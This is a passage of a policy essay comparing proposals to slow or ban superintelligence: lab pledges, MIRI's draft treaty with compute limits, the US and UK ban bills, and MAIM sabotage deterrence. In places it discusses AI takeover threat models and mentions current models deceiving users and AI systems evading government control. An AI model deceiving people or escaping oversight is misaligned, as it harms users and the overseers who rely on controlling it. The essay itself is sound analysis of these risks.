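OpenAI's other statements are harder to reconcile with restraint. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before "proceeding further". On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quoted the view that racing forward whatever the consequences "seems absurd" given the stakes. Yet OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. The July letter called for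 the means to slow this kind of development. Altman answered that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### Who builds the means of proof

If every lab waits for proof that the others have stopped, somebody has to build the means of proving it, and no lab has a strong commercial reason to do so. A lab that pays for a monitoring system alone gets little in return until its competitors join, and may then have to slow down. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were probably right to turn to a government, which can fund this work without expecting a profit and can negotiate with other governments.

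A lab can still make itself easy to check without its rivals' cooperation. It could keep auditable records of its training runs, admit outside inspectors, and let them publish what they find. This has drawbacks, including a risk that commercial secrets leak, but they are small compared with those of stopping. A lab that sincerely wants a verified slowdown should want to do this early, because its rivals will also need proof that it has slowed down.

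Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a first step towards such checks. With employee-like access, they could probably tell whether a known training run had stopped. They could not find a data centre the company had hidden, and they learn nothing about other developers. A full system would need similar teams at every frontier lab, including those in China, and a way to search for undeclared sites.

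Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who does not himself want a slowdown, suggested a stricter test of sincerity in June, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that if the lab with the best model wants a slowdown, it should give everyone else access to that model and bar itself from using it for frontier research. He claimed that "by definition" the frontier would then not advance, but this is wrong because another lab could use the model to build a better one. Still, he was right that the leader can hold back its own research without proof from anyone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild version of this.

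A lab could also settle in advance when its promise would take effect. It could name the developers that would have to stop, describe the evidence it would accept, and appoint an outsider to decide whether that evidence had arrived. If the lab carried on after the outsider ruled that its condition had been met, everyone could see that it had broken its word. None of the labs' 2026 texts does this.

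### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, disagrees with the labs that a pause should wait until rivals can be checked. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, including how to verify it. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down by other means.

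Lifland welcomes many of Amodei's measures but estimates that they would delay AI progress only a little. The group's modelling predicts that even a 60 to 90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These figures are all median forecasts, and Lifland says that those for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain, so the comparison between the measures is more informative than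 any single number.

In June, Favaro and Clark answered the call for a lone pause by writing that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would change who the front-runner was without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Their argument has some force when rivals are close behind, but it is weakened by Amodei's concession that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader pulls its competitors forward, they should slow down somewhat when it stops. Amodei also says that a company can still influence others' safety practices from behind, though less strongly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the concession about acceleration against Anthropic's strategy, arguing that its effort to lead on safety also induces other companies to race towards superintelligence.

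The answer also does not address part of Lifland's proposal, which calls for an agreement between countries and does not rely on one company stopping. If all the American labs paused together, none would fall behind another, and the remaining rivals would be foreign, above all in China. How dangerous such a pause would be depends partly on how long safety research takes. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, even if American labs went as slowly as they safely could, they would not have enough time, and the United States would need an agreement with China whether or not it paused first.

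A pause might make such an agreement more likely, because it requires a sacrifice and is therefore more convincing than a statement of intent. Or it might just give Chinese developers time to catch up. Lifland's fallback works only if the United States still has a lead when talks break down, so negotiators would have to agree on how each side can check the other before that lead ran out.

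## The case for a binding ban with inspections

Lifland's plan would let the United States resume development if talks with China failed. People who want a binding ban think that fallback offers little safety, because they expect a superintelligence made with present methods to be a catastrophe whoever makes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this view most bluntly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would lead to human extinction. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that drafted the treaty mentioned earlier.

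### Why one defector is enough

Developers train an AI system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals by hand. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to know how the system will act in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence with unintended goals would take control from people everywhere, including those in countries that had refused to build one. If they are right, a pledge would not protect anyone for long even if nine out of ten developers kept it.

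MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses from 2025 about the time needed to reach the current frontier, which may still be some way from superintelligence.

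MIRI's draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing that treaty, and North Korea did so after signing it and withdrawing. The world has so far survived these failures, but MIRI's researchers doubt that it would survive even one superintelligence. They therefore go further than the nuclear treaty and would require member states to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop anyone else from building one.

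The researchers do not think voluntary pledges can prevent superintelligence from being built. Some developers will refuse to make them, and those that do will suspect each other. If countries volunteered their chips for monitoring, Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding some.

If every capable developer agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger, none would want to build a superintelligence, and a promise would probably be enough. A ban needs inspectors and penalties because some developers, such as Amodei, believe that people can build superintelligence safely. So the case for a binding ban requires only that the danger is real and that at least one capable developer underestimates it.

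People can also support the ban without sharing the book's near certainty. MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the drawbacks of a ban and the chance that it fails matter more at 10% than at near certainty. The researchers concede that people would miss out on useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They answer the last objection by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

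Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a ban would sacrifice less than it seems to. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that tools lacking at least one of these traits could still provide most of the benefits people want from AI. He proposes legal caps of 10^27 FLOP on training a system and 10^20 FLOP per second on running one, about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's.

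Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the non-profit ControlAI, focuses on persuading legislators. California Insider quotes him as saying that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers". ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The one-defector argument implies that a ban in one country cannot be enough, but it would give that country inspectors and legal powers that it would need under a treaty anyway.

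### What MIRI's draft would prohibit

Article I of the draft agreement obliges each member state not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft, members are to assume that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors can then look for forbidden training runs without proving what a developer intended.

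Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Over 10^23 FLOP, if it is further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

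The 10^23 threshold applies to post-training, in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of data, and to any further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect.

Article V requires governments to put every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. By the formula given earlier, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15, useful FLOP a second. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10^24 FLOP in five years, as calculated earlier.

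MIRI's own figures, 7.3 days and two years, assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast on an H100. A cheat would probably choose the faster arithmetic, so an inspector would be safer planning around two years. That is still a long time to spend on a run that would by then be well behind the frontier.

The limit on post-training is easier to break. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, or in six months at the slower speed. Someone could download an openly available model and train it beyond the agreement's limit on hardware that nobody had to declare.

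MIRI's researchers considered setting the limit below 16 H100s, such as at 8, but smaller clusters are harder to find. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, while those below 100 may be quite difficult. Almost no individual owns 16 H100s, but MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university lab, so some academic researchers would have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

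### The models already over the line

Many existing models exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit. The draft's estimates are 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and about 30 had passed 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. There must be many more now.

MIRI's researchers accept this because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also want a margin because they expect better methods to make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, since it set limits below the size of existing fleets and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

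The agreement would still let people use existing models, partly because developers have released many of them openly and no government could recall every copy. The prohibition on large post-training runs is meant to stop anyone from making those copies much more capable.

This part of the August 2025 draft is out of date. The draft said that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. It warned that if a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive monitoring. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher. An agreement signed now would probably need strict controls on the use of the newest models, which the draft aimed to avoid.

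### Who would decide

Article III creates two bodies. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and classifies research. Its director-general can change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

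The council's two members are the United States and China because the most capable developers are there, and two governments can act faster than two hundred. But the council decides by consensus whether to approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site that any member state can request. While the council has only two members, either country could block an inspection of a site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

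A refusal would arouse suspicion, and the draft provides for both countries to run their own checks using their intelligence services. Each would therefore ultimately rely on its own spies and its ability to retaliate. The draft permits measures against violators from sanctions to military strikes. Adding members to the council, or barring the inspected country from voting, would make the inspections more credible, but the United States and China might then be less willing to sign.

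### Gathering the chips and limiting research

Governments would have 120 days to locate and register all clusters above the 16-chip limit. Owners could keep their chips and keep using them for permitted work. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, with monitoring added, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would generally have to move into shared facilities. Members would give two weeks' notice before transferring chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

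The proposed schedule gives authorities more than 120 days to find every cluster. Clusters above 10,000 H100s come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. According to the proposal's figures, 100 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. The owner of an undeclared cluster slightly smaller than that could therefore complete several forbidden runs before the two-year deadline. Starting with the largest clusters still makes sense, because they hold most of the world's AI chips and could break the limit within days or even hours.

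New chips would come under monitoring at the factory, as Article VI requires. Members could normally buy them from each other, but sales to countries outside the agreement would be refused by default. This would give governments a reason to join, since members could keep using AI chips under supervision and outsiders would struggle to get any. Inspectors would check what the chips in declared facilities were doing, and any chips they could not check would have to be switched off.

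Article VIII restricts research and is probably the most controversial part of the draft. The researchers write that they are "not excited" about it, but they think it necessary because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold every year. If that continued, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a 10^22 FLOP run, which nobody would have to report, could produce a model as capable as a 10^24 FLOP run does today. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to around two years of progress.

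Members would therefore have to restrict work on:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across scattered sites or evade the FLOP limits
- more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them

The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Checking compliance would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside some organisations. The companies' pledges described earlier contain nothing comparable, and a company could keep a pledge to limit its training runs while its researchers made each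 FLOP more productive.

### Starting in stages

The agreement has no end date. Its drafters say that a halt could last decades, and that before lifting it governments might want alignment research to show years of success, and agreement that its methods work on superintelligence. Amodei, by contrast, hopes for large safety gains from an extra year or two. A state could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

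MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. The draft therefore includes a possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels between officials, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems.
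3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would be useful even if the rest never happened, because they would help each government judge what the other was doing, but they would not slow anyone down. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advised against starting with smaller steps because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". The later draft presents the stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, so MIRI may not have changed its mind. In its summary, MIRI suggests that an alarming near miss or a surge of public support could make governments move much faster.

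Washington showed little sign of such a change in September 2026. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The day after that speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they had announced on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause work that got ahead of their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how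 this works in any other industry".

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, counts a system as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

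The word "match" makes the first definition very broad. It would cover a system about as capable as an ordinary professional in many fields, which Bostrom would not call superintelligent. It arguably covers some models already on sale. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story about the bill's introduction, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If the bill also says "exceeds", the sponsors narrowed the ban considerably in three weeks.

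The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Regulators can test for these capacities more easily than for the ability to overthrow a government. But current models sometimes deceive their users, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how regulators defined a capacity to deceive.

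Development of the most advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing such systems and get its approval before releasing them. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

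Unlike MIRI's draft, the sponsors' summary gives no FLOP limit. Under it, the United States would stop first and seek international agreements afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. MIRI's estimate of a six-month American lead supports their objection. The sponsors' answer is to make it official US policy to pursue a worldwide ban through diplomacy, cooperation with allies and export controls.

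Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law, and unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

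### Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The text published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or evade the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would allow a brilliant scientific system that could do none of these things, but it might ban a narrower system that is good at sabotage.

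Since no developer could wait to see whether its system met that definition, most of the bill deals with three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, which must include computing power. The home secretary would designate important suppliers, who would have to record who used their chips, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose.
- Skills, meaning the ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these.
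- Accelerants, chiefly automated AI research. Deliberately working towards this would be a crime.

The rule on automated research would affect developers most directly. It applies when an AI system shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company whose engineers approve a design and then have an AI write the code could probably continue to do so. A company that tried to build an automated AI researcher, as OpenAI intends to, would probably break the law if it did a substantial part of the work in Britain.

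It would be a crime to try to develop superintelligence, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. A person who did so intentionally could not use compliance with a code of practice or a "self-regulatory" commitment, such as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a defence. Individuals could receive life sentences. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would order the destruction of the models and equipment involved, except any needed as evidence.

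Under the bill, inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test AI systems without letting the company watch. The home secretary could order a company to suspend work that seemed likely to contribute to superintelligence, or issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months even if the company had broken no rule. These powers are much stronger than those of the auditors in the White House accord. The bill's prohibitions would bind the British government as well as companies.

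The ban would not apply to work done wholly abroad, so a developer could escape it by leaving the country. The bill would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections, hold international meetings of ministers at least twice a year, and report to Parliament on its progress.

The bill is unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP and not the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Sobel, who says the coalition behind ControlAI's campaign includes more than 125 parliamentarians, wants the government to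 put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

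## The case that no ban can or should be enforced

Opponents of a ban argue that it would fail, because somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and that it would be a mistake even if everyone obeyed it. Amodei, who rejects a pause, argues both. The claims need different answers, because better inspections would make a ban more likely to work but would also give the inspectors more power.

### Why a ban might fail

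The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposed the Sanders and Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States did, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage and remove none of the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said much the same about a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

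This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone. Castro does not discuss the part of the bill that would have the country seek a worldwide ban, and the objection would not apply to a treaty that also bound China. Opponents therefore also need to show that the two governments would not sign such a treaty, or would not keep it.

One reason to expect this is that governments see AI as a source of national power. According to the Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Beijing sees AI as a crucial driver of "comprehensive national power". In the United States, the national security think tank NIPP (2026) considers independent, cutting-edge AI essential to being a great power, for economic and military reasons.

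Another reason is distrust. In his September essay on slowing down, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese firms' remote use of foreign data centres. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told Qi, who writes for the state-run Global Times, that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. A state newspaper has its own reasons for printing this, but most governments would be suspicious if the leader of the race proposed a slowdown alongside a plan to cut off their chips.

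Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why even sincere promises might not reassure anyone. They consider a promise by the United States never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A penalty for breaking it that looks heavy today might seem trivial to a state that had gained overwhelming power, and the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office. Both problems would affect a promise not to build superintelligence. The first would be less severe, though, because a state that has kept such a promise has not yet gained the power to ignore the penalty.

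Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations about Anthropic's June proposal, Gordon Goldstein lists five obstacles to a joint slowdown. Four come from Anthropic's paper: the shortage of time, the ease of hiding a training run, the need to check every serious developer, and the need for chip designers and manufacturers to take part. The fifth, which Goldstein says Anthropic left out, is China. He thinks that Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead, and that no global pause is possible without China.

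The shortage of time may be the hardest of these to overcome. Goldstein puts AI that can improve itself perhaps two years away. He also reports that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has more than quadrupled each year since 2022. An inventory of chips would quickly go out of date at that rate. But rapid growth also helps a regime that registers chips at the factory. If capacity keeps quadrupling, registration could cover three quarters of the total after one year and about 94% after two, even if inspectors never found any older chips.

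An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Despite the obstacles he describes, Goldstein thinks a collective effort is better than doing nothing, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

A ban that only some developers obey might be worse than none. The careful developers would stop, and those that continued in secret would have to avoid outside auditors and could not openly share their safety findings. But a secret project would have fewer chips and find it harder to recruit, so it would probably take longer to build superintelligence. Whether such a ban reduces the danger depends on how long the delay is and how everyone else uses it.

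### Why a ban might be a mistake even if it worked

Castro also objects that a ban would sacrifice too much. He expects more capable AI to speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He calls these benefits "already tangible" and says many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety work to continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

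The benefits people already get from AI come from existing models, which a ban on superintelligence could leave alone. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further, because it would also pause advanced AI development and its published summary defines superintelligence very broadly. Castro's objection is therefore stronger against their bill than against a narrow ban. Even a narrow ban would do real harm if superintelligence could cure diseases decades sooner, because people who might have lived would die in the meantime. Supporters of a ban reply that superintelligence would cure no one if it destroyed civilisation, so the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and whether waiting would make it less likely.

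Some opponents of a ban worry more about concentrated power than about lost benefits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hands-off camp that opposes even export controls on AI chips, on the grounds that they would concentrate power. A ban with inspections would concentrate it far more. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve many training runs well below the frontier. A great deal of AI research would then need permission from both governments, which could decide which universities, companies and countries received it. Officials could also use a register of every large cluster, and the authority to shut clusters down, against their political critics or their friends' competitors.

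A ban could fail to stop some developers and still give inspectors too much power over others. A university would declare its chips and submit to inspection, while an army might hide a data centre and carry on. Supporters of a ban need to show that inspectors could find the army's data centre, and that courts or rival governments could keep those inspectors in check.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known alternative to a ban comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They take the dangers of superintelligence seriously but dismiss voluntary pauses. They argue that militaries want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would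 assume the other was continuing in secret.

They propose to rely on fear instead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later restated and defended, has six steps:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
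2. Its rivals could not trust it to use this power peacefully, and they would be in danger too if it lost control of the system. Either way, they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This would probably take months or years, which would give rivals time to react.
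4. Frontier AI projects are easy to damage. They depend on huge data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security.
5. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could start by covertly degrading training runs and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.
6. A state that expected all this would not make an open bid for dominance.

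Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so a saboteur does not need to survive a first strike or even reveal its identity. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last forever, but they hope it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

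Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival militaries in effect enforce a ban on unilateral superintelligence without a treaty. States do not need to trust one another, but each still needs to know what the others are doing.

### What a saboteur would need to know

A state has to recognise a bid for superintelligence early enough to stop it, without mistaking ordinary business for one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that, for this to work, AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want labs to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Anthropic, however, delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better.

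In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to expect that rivals' progress in AI will be hard to observe. Chips and data centres are incomplete signs of progress, since a better algorithm can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and research is spread across many labs and sites. Finally, spying on a rival's project looks much like stealing from it, so it could raise tensions.

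False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 2% of the large projects a state watches are real bids for superintelligence, and that its analysts flag 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects, so almost three quarters of the alarms would be false. A government that bombed a data centre after each alarm would mostly hit harmless projects. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

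Inspections would reduce such errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular. A state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but under MAIM it can see its rival's work properly only after its threat has succeeded. The state could instead threaten other targets until its rival admitted inspectors, but Abecassis thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

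Abecassis would rather move the red line back from automated research to something easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States would then deter the development of advanced AI in general and lose some of its benefits. They would also need to count chips, as they would under MIRI's treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues already want governments to track AI chips and be able to disable them remotely, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could monitor each other with location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They concede that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. Supporters of conditional pledges agree, so the two camps could work on many of the same monitoring tools.

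### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival wreck it. If so, it might as well try. Suppose that success would be worth G to the state, that failure would cost it c more than stopping voluntarily, and that it expects to succeed with probability q. Trying is worthwhile on average when

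q × G > (1 − q) × c, or q > c ÷ (G + c).

If a state that tries to build superintelligence and fails loses only the project, any chance of success is enough to make it try. If success is worth 100 to the state and failure carries an extra penalty of 10, it would still try if it thought its chance of success was better than about 9%. To deter a determined state, its rivals would have to threaten much more than the loss of the project, and that would bring them closer to war.

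Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid would be expensive even before anyone attacked it, because the state would have to harden its data centres and would have less left for research. Refusing to back down after milder sabotage would also reveal the state's intentions and justify a stronger response. They add that MAIM is useful even if it fails to stop a bid, because it could slow the project and steer it away from the riskiest methods. This defence is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the original argument, which was that no state would dare to try.

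The threat to attack or sabotage a rival's AI projects may not be credible either. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough that nobody could clearly define.

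Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself causes this danger, and that states would be tempted to attack each other whether or not anyone had written down a doctrine. Agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would at least make the attacks more predictable. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the US power grid that way. But a state might not notice that its rival had automated AI research, whereas a blackout is obvious.

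Some critics doubt that a single state could gain such a commanding lead. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China is probably only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea as an example of the hype around military AI.

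Delaney has since given personal estimates for the steps of the argument, assuming that the United States leads. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%, the chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war at 60%. The chance of all three is about 25%. Even then, Delaney thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification, because a state that could not check its rivals would be under pressure to break out of the standoff first.

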